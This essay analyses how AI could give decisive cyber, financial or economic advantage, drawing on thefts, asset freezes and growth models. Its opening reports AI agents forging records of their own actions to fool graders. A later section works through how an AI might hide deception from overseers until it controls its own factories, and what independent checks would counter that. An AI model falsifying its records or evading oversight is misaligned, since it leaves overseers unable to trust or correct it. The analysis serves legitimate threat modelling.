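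The evidence on concealment is weaker. Some agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found such forgeries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. All the forgeries were small tests, and the reasoning METR saw was about fooling the grader, not people. METR found no sign that the agents had managed to rewrite earlier records by 13 July. The agents also made little effort to hide their written reasoning, which often stated what they were doing. An AI trying to deceive its overseers would presumably be more careful.

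The investigators, however, had more than a thousand very long transcripts and six days on site, so they had to rely on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. Hugging Face used a more independent model, GLM-5.2, after the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack logs. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face ran it on its own computers.

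### How much of a lead AI gives an attacker

In April 2026, three months before the break-in, Anthropic warned about AI hacking and gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the program do something it should not.

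The model was better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried the new model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

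Quinn reported that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. OpenAI's agents have since shown that AI can gain deep access to a working company's network for a weekend.

In a contest, being able to find flaws that nobody else can find matters more than exploiting them quickly. An attacker may be able to use a secret flaw for years, but if defenders can find the same flaw, the attacker can use it only until they repair it. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that Mythos Preview shortened the time defenders have for repairs, but did not clearly give its owner a stock of flaws that others could not find.

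Over a longer period, better tools may help defenders more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains a result that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe published in 2019: when both sides invest little in security, a bit more investment tends to help the attacker, but when both already invest a lot, it helps the defender. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, which on average number

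100 × p × (1 − p)

If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker has nine it can use. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50 percent, then falls to nine at 90 percent and about one at 99 percent. At 99 percent, there is still a 63 percent chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw, which may be all it needs. That chance falls to about 10 percent once both sides find 99.9 percent of the flaws.

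In real software, programmers keep adding flaws, but two copies of the same AI will often find the same ones, which favours a defender that searches before release. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that defenders may not be able to afford to use the most powerful AI on everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate it on one part. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could still gain more from AI than attackers if they use their power to slow an attacker down, but considers this far from guaranteed.

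The US National Academies expect AI to raise the risks in the near term and think the advantage could later shift to defenders. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, written a month after the Hugging Face attack, makes much the same forecast. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study Burdette (2026) worked on, recommends that American forces use AI in ways that build on cyber resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it. But a later advantage won't help defenders against an attack that succeeds in the first few months after a new model appears. If that attack also gives the attacker control of the defender's own AI tools, the defender may never gain that advantage.

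### Damage that people repaired

The victims of the most damaging cyber attacks to date noticed them immediately, unlike in Shulman's scenario. On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. They spread it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it had reached companies around the world. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

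Maersk, a Danish company that handled nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping, lost almost its entire computer network. Staff took bookings on their own phones and kept records on paper. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said it had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while the volume of goods it handled fell by only about 20 percent. The attack cost Maersk up to $300 million, but the company kept its ships, customers and place in the market.

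Maersk was also lucky. NotPetya had wiped nearly all the servers that recorded who could use what on its network, which the company had relied on to back each other up. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Staff flew its data to England and used it to rebuild the network. Without the power cut, Maersk would have had no clean copy of the system it needed most, even though the attackers had not been targeting the company.

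About an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russia tried to gain a military advantage with a cyber attack. Its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers in Ukraine and across Europe to a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept producing electricity. A senior Ukrainian official called the attack a huge loss of communications at the very start of the war. But the satellite was undamaged, Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems within about a month.

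Such results are typical, according to Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (RAND, 2026). Cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects, because attackers could not predict what their operations would do, secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts. NotPetya is an example of unpredictable effects, since it also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Sulmeyer expects AI to change this mainly by making expertise less scarce. The record of repaired damage is therefore weaker evidence about future attacks than it looks, because human teams were too small to attempt anything as broad as Shulman's scenario.

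### When a cyber lead is a lock and when it is a head start

The value of a cyber attack that the victims notice depends on what the attacker can do before they recover. In 2022 Russia had an army ready to exploit the hours after the Viasat attack, and it still failed to take Kyiv. An AI without robots would have no army to send, so it would have to stay hidden until it could manage without people.

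An AI has to hide its deception for longer if its factories take longer to build. Suppose overseers have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering that their systems are lying to them. If the AI needs six months to build its own industrial base, it has a 74 percent chance of staying hidden throughout. If it needs the thirty months that *AI 2027* allows, the chance falls to 21 percent. Restoring the 74 percent chance would require cutting the monthly risk of discovery to 1 percent.

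The risk of discovery is probably highest at the start, while the attacker is still changing records and has not yet reached every monitor. Later, people who have trusted a system for a year may check it less often, and each new piece of software the AI writes for them gives it another place to hide. A long interval therefore helps people much less if they stop checking.

Overseers also need to be able to act on what they find. If they discover the deception but every system they could rebuild from is corrupt, or nobody with authority believes them, the attacker keeps its lead. They can overcome that lead only if they have kept something outside the attacker's reach, such as an old copy of the software on a disconnected disk, a monitor from a different developer, or inspectors who count the robots leaving a factory instead of reading the total on a screen. They would have to set this up before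 the attack, because afterwards the AI they ask to design it might be the attacker.

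## Money that moves at once and ownership that takes longer

An AI without factories might try to buy them, or steal the money to do so. Trading programs already commit huge sums in seconds, so money can move as fast as a cyber attack. But the buyer mostly gets promises that other people have to keep.

### From an order to secure possession

Suppose a company buys a factory for $50 million and orders its bank to pay. In clearing, the banks and any clearing house between them check the order and work out who owes what. In settlement, the money moves from the buyer's account to the seller's. **Settlement finality** is the point at which nobody can lawfully or technically undo the payment or trade. The company now owns the factory on paper. If the seller has changed the locks, the company still needs enforcement, which means a court to rule in its favour and officers to get it into the building.

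Share trades, payments and enforcement move at very different speeds. An American share trade normally settles on the next business day. Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, is faster. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), a lawsuit over a theft from its New York account, describes Fedwire transfers as same-day, in many cases instantaneous, and often final when sent. Enforcement has no timetable and can take years.

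Finality stops the payment system from reversing a payment, but a court can still order the recipient to pay the money back, and a government can forbid banks to deal with the recipient. A bank balance is a claim on a bank, a share is a claim on a company, and a title deed is worth little unless courts and police enforce it. The holder depends on others to honour these claims until it can enforce them alone. Cryptocurrency is the closest to an exception, because anyone with the secret key to an account can move the coins without a bank's consent. But coins produce nothing, so the holder still has to find somebody who will accept them in exchange for goods.

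A purchase or theft therefore settles a contest only if nobody can undo it before the new holder can defend what it gained.

### Two thefts of ether

In the spring of 2016, thousands of people invested in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger shared by many independent computers, and its currency is ether. The program paid out money before it updated the balance, and on 17 June a thief used this flaw to withdraw the same funds repeatedly. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $60 million, when all of Ethereum was worth about $1.5 billion.

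The thief could not spend the ether yet because the program had moved it into an offshoot of the fund, and the fund's rules kept it there temporarily. On the day of the theft, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin (2016), told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker could not withdraw any of it for at least another 27 days or so.

Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about what to do. Developers first planned a software change that would only freeze the ether, but they dropped it when researchers found that attackers could use it to jam the network. They then proposed a "hard fork", a change of rules that would move the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single body, including the Ethereum Foundation, could decide whether to fork, so a vote would set the default in the foundation's software. He warned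 that the change would become impractical if users did not adopt it soon.

The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. This was later than Buterin's minimum, but the thief also had to get a withdrawal proposal approved under the offshoot's own procedure. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reports that the fork moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 percent of miners, who ran the computers that extended the ledger, accepted it. Friendly hackers had taken much of that ether when they drained the rest of the fund to protect it, so the thief never held that part.

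Some users refused to accept the change and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed. Morris (2016) reported in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* that the thief still controlled about 5 percent of Ethereum Classic's tokens, worth $6 million or $7 million. The dissenters argued that a blockchain is supposed to be irreversible, even after a crime, and that some people who lobbied for the fork stood to get their own money back.

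On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The transfer had no holding period, and according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, employees realised something was wrong only after the funds had moved. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) named the culprits five days later. By then, the hackers had converted some of the money and spread it over thousands of addresses.

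A few people suggested that Ethereum should reverse this theft too. Blockworks' *The Ethereum 'rollback' idea was a joke* explains why nobody serious in the Ethereum community was asking for that. In 2016 the stolen ether was in one place, so the fork could move it without touching anyone else's transactions. After the Bybit theft, a true rollback would have undone every transaction made since.

ForkLog quotes Bybit's chief executive as saying in April 2025 that 68.57 percent of the stolen money was still traceable, 27.59 percent had "gone dark" and 3.84 percent was frozen. The MSMT, a team from eleven countries that monitors sanctions on North Korea, says the thieves had cashed out all of it by September, so being able to trace much of the money had not enabled anyone to stop them.

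### A bank theft and a cancelled morning of trading

Bangladesh's central bank keeps most of its foreign reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On Thursday 4 February 2016, hackers inside the central bank's computers sent New York 35 payment orders totaling $951 million within about four hours. According to Das and Spicer's reconstruction for Reuters, the New York Fed rejected all the orders because the hackers had left out the names of intermediary banks. The hackers added the names and sent the orders again, and five went through automatically, for a total of $101 million.

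Staff held back the other thirty orders, partly by luck, because some of the orders named a bank branch in Jupiter Street, Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions. A person familiar with the case called it a "total fluke" that the full amount had not gone out.

Here the delays helped the thieves. They had disabled the printer that would have shown Bangladesh Bank the New York Fed's questions, and the Bangladeshi weekend had begun. When officials in Dhaka discovered the theft on Saturday, they sent emails to an address that the New York Fed read only on weekdays. On Monday evening, four days after the theft began, the New York Fed told them it had alerted the other banks. The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* recounts how two banks had by then saved $20 million by querying a payment to Sri Lanka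 that contained the misspelling "fundation". The other $81 million had gone to accounts under false names in Manila, and from there into casinos.

Bangladesh is still trying to recover the $81 million. By mid-2026, it had recovered about $15 million from a casino owner, and some $66 million was still missing, according to The Daily Observer. The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025) reports that a court ordered the confiscation of the full amount from the bank in Manila. But a court in Dhaka cannot send its officers into a bank in Manila, so Bangladesh now also depends on others to honour its claim.

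In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades, though no one had stolen anything. Russia is a large producer of nickel, and after it invaded Ukraine the price rose from about $29,000 a tonne on Friday 4 March to over $100,000 early on Tuesday 8 March. A Chinese producer and others had bet heavily on a lower price. The exchange feared that its clearing house would have to demand nearly $20 billion in extra collateral and that several members would default. It suspended nickel trading at 8.15 that morning, and around noon it cancelled every trade made since midnight.

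The exchange could cancel the trades because its rules allowed it, and because buyers had agreed to take delivery later, usually in three months, so no metal had to be returned. Two trading firms, Elliott and Jane Street, sued for about $472 million in lost profits. The High Court in London ruled against them in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The British financial regulator later fined the exchange £9.2 million for poor controls during the price surge, but the trades stayed cancelled.

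| Case | Speed of the move | Delay before the gain was usable | Who could reverse it | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Hours | At least 27 days | Ethereum's miners and users together | Investors could reclaim their ether; the thief kept $6–7 million on the old ledger |
| Bybit, 2025 | Almost immediate | None | Nobody for the whole sum; exchanges could freeze what reached them | Less than 4 percent frozen after two months |
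| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | About four hours to send the orders | None for five payments; manual review for thirty | The New York Fed before payment, other banks and courts afterwards | $850 million never left; about $35 million of the $101 million paid out |
| London nickel, 2022 | One morning | Usually three months until delivery | The exchange | All trades since midnight cancelled, without compensation |

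### When a delay gives people leverage

A delay gives people leverage if something holds the assets in place, an authority can act, people broadly agree that the move was illegitimate, and reversing it doesn't cost too much. Some of these conditions can partly make up for the lack of others. The London exchange had clear authority, so it could overrule traders who thought their profits were legitimate. Ethereum had nobody in charge, so its users had to persuade one another, and because a minority disagreed, the thief still ended up with several million dollars.

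The hold has to last longer than it takes to notice the move, decide what to do and do it. It also limits how many people a reversal would hurt. Once stolen money starts to circulate, innocent people accept it, spend it and lend it, and each transaction adds to that number. Ethereum could undo the DAO theft after 33 days with little harm to bystanders, but by the time the FBI had named the Bybit thieves, the same remedy would have harmed a great many.

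An authority that already exists can act much faster than one that people have to assemble. In April 2026, thieves took $292 million from Kelp DAO, another cryptocurrency project, and left part of it on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum has an elected council with emergency powers. *Security Council Emergency Action* (Arbitrum Security Council, 2026) describes how the council changed the network's software just long enough to freeze 30,766 ether. *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (The Block, 2026) reported the freeze days after the theft.

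Returning the money was harder. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reports that Arbitrum's members voted to release it for the victims, but a court order of 1 May blocked the release. People who held old terrorism judgments against North Korea wanted the ether as compensation, arguing that North Korea had stolen it. A freeze can therefore deprive a thief of money long before its ownership is settled.

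### Buying factories at machine speed

If an AI buys things openly and pays for them, there is no theft to reverse. It could place orders for shares, land and supplies through thousands of companies in an afternoon, and each seller might be happy with the price. People would then probably be slow to agree that the move was illegitimate, if they ever agreed.

Large purchases, however, have waiting periods. American competition law usually makes the parties to a big merger wait 30 days. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, has 45 days for a first review and can take another 45 to investigate. It can also act after a sale. The Chinese company Kunlun finished buying the dating app Grindr in 2018 but had to sell it in 2020 because the committee objected to Kunlun's access to users' personal data.

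An AI might avoid these reviews by making many small purchases through companies that seem unconnected. But the law does not recognise an AI as an owner, so people would have to sign for those companies, and any of these people could go to the police or keep the property for themselves.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) includes a rough calculation for a single AI company that wants to own more than half of the world's productive physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion in total. At $1 trillion a year, buying half would take two centuries, even if sellers never raised their prices. The company would therefore have to build most of what it needed, so its success would depend on how fast factories can multiply.

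However, a buyer may need only a small part of the economy to beat a rival. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that chip plants use for the most advanced chips. Whoever controlled ASML could decide which competitors got new chips, so governments would very likely block a sale. An AI company could instead sign contracts for next year's chips and leave its rivals with none. But it would then own only a promise of chips that did not exist yet, and the American government could use the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers in the United States fill other orders first.

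In his interview with Patel, Shulman said that nobody could build a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions of dollars. Everything stolen from Bybit would fund the American armed forces for little more than half a day. But Shulman thought an AI could use such money to hire people over the internet, including criminals, who wouldn't need to know who was paying them.

North Korea's thefts qualify his point. The MSMT estimates that stolen cryptocurrency provided about a third of the country's foreign currency revenue in 2024 and, according to The Express Tribune, found that the proceeds go into nuclear and missile programmes. But North Korea already had an army, weapons factories and a territory where no foreign court can reach them. It was short of foreign currency, which the thefts supplied. Stolen money is much more useful to a state like that than to an AI that has only the money.

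### Freezing and seizing what the winner has bought

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves within days. They could do this because Western institutions held the reserves as entries in their books. Russia could no longer spend that money, but it kept its oil fields, arms factories and soldiers, and went on fighting. An asset freeze would work the same way on an AI that had won a conflict with other AI systems, or on its owner. It would hurt most while the winner's gains were still balances and contracts, and much less once they were factories that the winner controlled.

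A government can also expropriate a factory, taking it by law with or without compensation. This works best when the factory is on the government's own soil and can run without its former owner. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because it feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of them. In November the Dutch government suspended its order.

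An owner can fight back against nationalisation, as Iran found after it took over its British-run oil industry in 1951. Iran had the wells and the law on its side, but Britain withdrew its technicians and kept most customers away, and Iran's exports fell almost to nothing. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and the next year a group of Western companies began running the industry.

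An AI that ran its own factories could have much of this power without a foreign state behind it. If it designed the machines and controlled their software, officials who seized a plant might be unable to operate it. If its systems also ran the tax office, the power grid and the army's supplies, the government could not cut it off without disabling itself. Forethought expects a company in this position to deliberately make the government overreliant on its services, and to lobby and go to court to gain time. It also expects governments to have strong national security reasons to step in, since industrial strength on that scale can become military power.

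A government that wants to be able to expropriate an owner must do so, or prepare to, while it can still manage without that owner. It could require that some people know how to run the plants, that essential services have a second supplier, and that police and soldiers have equipment the owner cannot switch off. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, closing the special economic zones would have taken only an order in early 2028. By 2030, the two governments would have had to fight the robots inside, with generals who took advice from the AI that supplied them.

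## Economic and territorial leads that grow on their own

A country can overtake its rivals without attacking them or buying them out if its economy grows faster than theirs for long enough. The rivals may still get richer every year, and nobody has to break a law or a treaty. In August 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without acting aggressively, by outgrowing the rest of the world. He left aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

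### How a constant lead becomes a widening one

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Economies of 60 and 40 grow to 120 and 80 after one doubling, and the larger is still one and a half times the size of the smaller.

**Superexponential growth** is growth whose rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson expects it once AI and robots can do practically all human work. A country today can spend its output on more machines, but it cannot quickly make more workers. If it could build workers too, they would produce the output to build still more of them. He illustrates this with the equation

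Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k at 0.001, the economy that starts at 60 grows at 6 percent a year at first and the one that starts at 40 grows at 4 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Growth rates at that moment |
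|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 6% and 4% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.25 | 15% and 7% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 60% and 10% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 13.5 | 150% and 11% |

Both economies follow the same path, with the smaller one always eight years and four months behind. That delay matters far more when output doubles in a year than when doubling takes more than a decade. Davidson gives a similar example in which both countries grow at 3 percent a year and the leader's economy is 50 percent larger, which puts it about 14 years ahead. If the **doubling time**, the time a quantity takes to double, later falls to two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other.

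People in the smaller country would see no sign of defeat, because their output rises by 150 percent in 15 years and grows faster every year. But if the equation included everything that affects the outcome, they would have lost on the first day, because under it the smaller economy can never catch up.

The equation makes the larger economy infinite after 16 years and eight months, so a shortage of energy, materials or something else must slow growth before then. Once the leader reaches such a limit, the follower can close the gap, unless the leader has used its advantage in the meantime. The equation also treats output as a single substance and leaves out trade, copying, governments and war.

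Growth may never speed up this much. Davidson's argument depends on output doubling every couple of years, or growing about 40 percent a year, and he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares an economy of autonomous AI agents with one where AI remains a tool, and finds that growth is on average 3.8 percentage points a year higher with the agents. The agent economy would be about 3.6 times as large as the other by 2045, but its growth would still be far slower than Davidson's argument requires.

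### Who has more than half

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country got the new technology at once and the others kept trading among themselves, their bloc would be three times as large as the American economy and would outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing everyone else, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output.

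Davidson thinks the leader in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. A similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would raise the United States to roughly 70 percent, or China to two thirds. The precedent is weak, because Britain took four centuries to gain seven percentage points and never came close to half.

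A coalition could start from a higher share. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 percent of the world's output. That is barely enough. If any member left, even Australia with its 1.5 percent, the rest would fall below half, so each could demand a lot in return for staying.

Members of a bloc might also worry about being left behind later. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, that AI might help its members make binding promises, and that a single country's government can stop part of the country from breaking away. His point about governments is persuasive, but it applies only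 to a country that passes the halfway mark alone.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading tomorrow, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms.

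The example works because both sides lose the same proportion. If the leader lost two-thirds of its 60 while its rivals lost only half of their 40, each side would have 20 and the lead would be gone. An AI leader that depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese chip plants could easily lose a larger share than its rivals.

### Copying the leader

**Technological diffusion** is the spread of a leader's technology to rivals through trade, copying, spying or theft. Davidson finds it the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, which is partly how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a graph of how the model improved with more computing per answer, and Davidson thinks this graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the answers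 of any AI they can buy access to, and take apart any robot or chip they can get.

In the growth equation, copying would give the follower a higher k. If the smaller economy's k were 0.0015 and the larger one's stayed at 0.001, the larger economy would remain 1.5 times the size of the smaller. If the smaller economy's k were 0.0018, it would overtake the larger in a little over ten years. A lead that looks overwhelming when both sides have the same k can therefore disappear if the follower gets somewhat more growth from each unit of output.

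To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. When an American firm sells a new machine abroad, both countries get richer, but the buyer's country also learns something, and the firm has no reason to charge for that. Many Americans would also object to shutting out other democracies and making every country poorer, including their own. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might block the sales anyway, using obedient AI to run the government.

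Even if the United States has a big lead in AI, Davidson also expects most manufacturing to take place elsewhere. AI supplies expertise, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are in other countries. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Either way, the German government could tax the output and send police to the factories, because they would be on its territory.

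Kokotajlo was not reassured by this. In the comments on the essay, he pointed out to Davidson that European colonisers also built many factories, mines and railways on African, American and Indian soil. Davidson agreed that the comparison was chilling.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to prevent diffusion, and he is unsure whether it would make that effort. He thinks the most likely scenario is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

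Kokotajlo mainly objected that copying happens at human speed. Foreign engineers need months or years to take a product apart, understand it and set up their own production. If AI makes the leader's technology advance a hundred times faster than normal, the engineers won't work any faster, and whatever they copy will be obsolete by the time they can make it. At that pace, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Spying would get harder too, because fewer and fewer of the people a spy could recruit would know anything important.

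Davidson asked why copying should speed up any less than inventing if AI does both. He was imagining followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining followers many months behind. Davidson accepted that in a very fast takeoff a six-month lead might be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expected rapid software progress to end eventually, after which the followers' AI would catch up. If the industrial build-out still had years to go, the followers could then catch up in industry too.

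Slow industrial growth would then help the followers a great deal, because a leader whose industry takes years to multiply may lose its lead in AI before turning it into machines. But Kokotajlo expected software and industrial growth to overlap, so that by the time a rival's AI was good enough, the leader would already own more than half of the industry that mattered.

Whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world also depends on how fast it grows before others catch up. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of factories and robots, and a nine-month lead. If its factories and robots doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion worth, more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion. If they took about a year to double, which is Davidson's own estimate for the time just after AI can do all human work, it would have $1.7 trillion. Davidson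 thinks a company is unlikely to succeed, though he later decided that he had underrated its chances, because the nine months should start after AI has finished its fastest improvement.

### Two outcomes in a model from RAND

How strong does copying have to be to stop a lead from growing? An economist at RAND, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model of a leader and a follower to find out. It tracks three gaps between them: x in technology, meaning how good their AI is, z in deployment, meaning how widely their economies use it, and h in hardware such as chips and data centres. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the two sides are level. The gaps change at these rates:

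dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × (the excess of z over h, if any)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The three λ values determine how each gap would change by itself. A negative λ means the gap closes as the follower catches up, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI speeds up the invention of still better AI, which many writers call an intelligence explosion. The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI widely helps improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and a shortage of hardware limits its use (τ). The leader also spends part of its extra income, y, on hardware (μ).

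After the head start, the gaps either shrink towards zero or keep growing. The size of the head start does not determine which of these happens. If hardware is plentiful and both λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, the gaps grow when

βρ > λ₁λ₂

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though each gap would close if the two were not connected.

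When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly to profits, a lead grows if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). With λ₁ at −0.2 and λ₃ at −0.25, a leader with μ at 0.05 needs β above 0.8. If it reinvests twice as much, raising μ to 0.1, it needs β above only 0.3. A chip shortage can protect a leader that outspends its rival on chips, though it also seems to hold the leader back.

Sytsma calls a lead that keeps growing a decisive economic advantage, meaning that, barring a large outside shock, the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. He ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half of the runs, and the lead faded in about a fifth. In the rest, the gap grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

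These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs, and those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λ₁, about 5 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. The upper limit of 0.50 is partly guesswork, since it assumes that half of all software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed stays out of the follower's reach. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up AI research should therefore expect far fewer runaway leads than in the headline result.

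Sytsma then reran the cases that had ended in a hundredfold gap, letting the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

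| Cause of the growing gap | Denial, medium | Denial, strong | Containment, medium | Containment, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | 6.2% | 11.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Use and reinvestment only | 67.5% | 92.8% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Where the lead grew only through use and reinvestment, strong denial still worked in more than nine out of ten runs at a fivefold gap, so that gap was not a decision point. Where AI was speeding up its own development, even strong denial usually only delayed the result, by a little over a year on average.

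Sytsma's main conclusion is that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. In a summary with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he warns that a policy that works at a twofold gap may fail at a fivefold or tenfold one. As in Lanchester's model of attrition, the side that is behind needs more help the longer it waits. When AI speeds up AI research, strong denial that begins early prevents a hundredfold gap about 25 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as strong denial that begins at a fivefold gap. Acting early helps less in the other runs, where strong denial works almost equally well over a range of early starting points and delay clearly weakens only the milder versions.

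Acting early is also harder to justify, because a small gap looks much the same whether it is about to fade or to grow. Sytsma suggests watching how fast AI use spreads, how much income goes into hardware and how much AI improves through use. A follower that waits for proof may act too late, but one that tries to cut off its rival's chips early may start a serious dispute over a lead that would have faded. In his summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about ten years when AI speeds up AI research and about 14.5 years otherwise, so a follower might have several years to find out whether the gap will grow.

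The model leaves out allies, third countries and wars, and it assumes that AI does what its owners want. It also keeps the λ values fixed however large the gap gets. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would tend to settle at a very large size instead of growing forever.

A hundredfold gap in income would not by itself give the richer country control of the poorer one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. When a critic pointed this out, Davidson agreed that he should have addressed it. He replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which might eventually let the richer country disarm the other.

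### Claiming what nobody owns

Davidson's other route to dominance is to take unowned resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that controlled most of the rest would have an economy larger than any possible on Earth, without taking any territory from its rivals.

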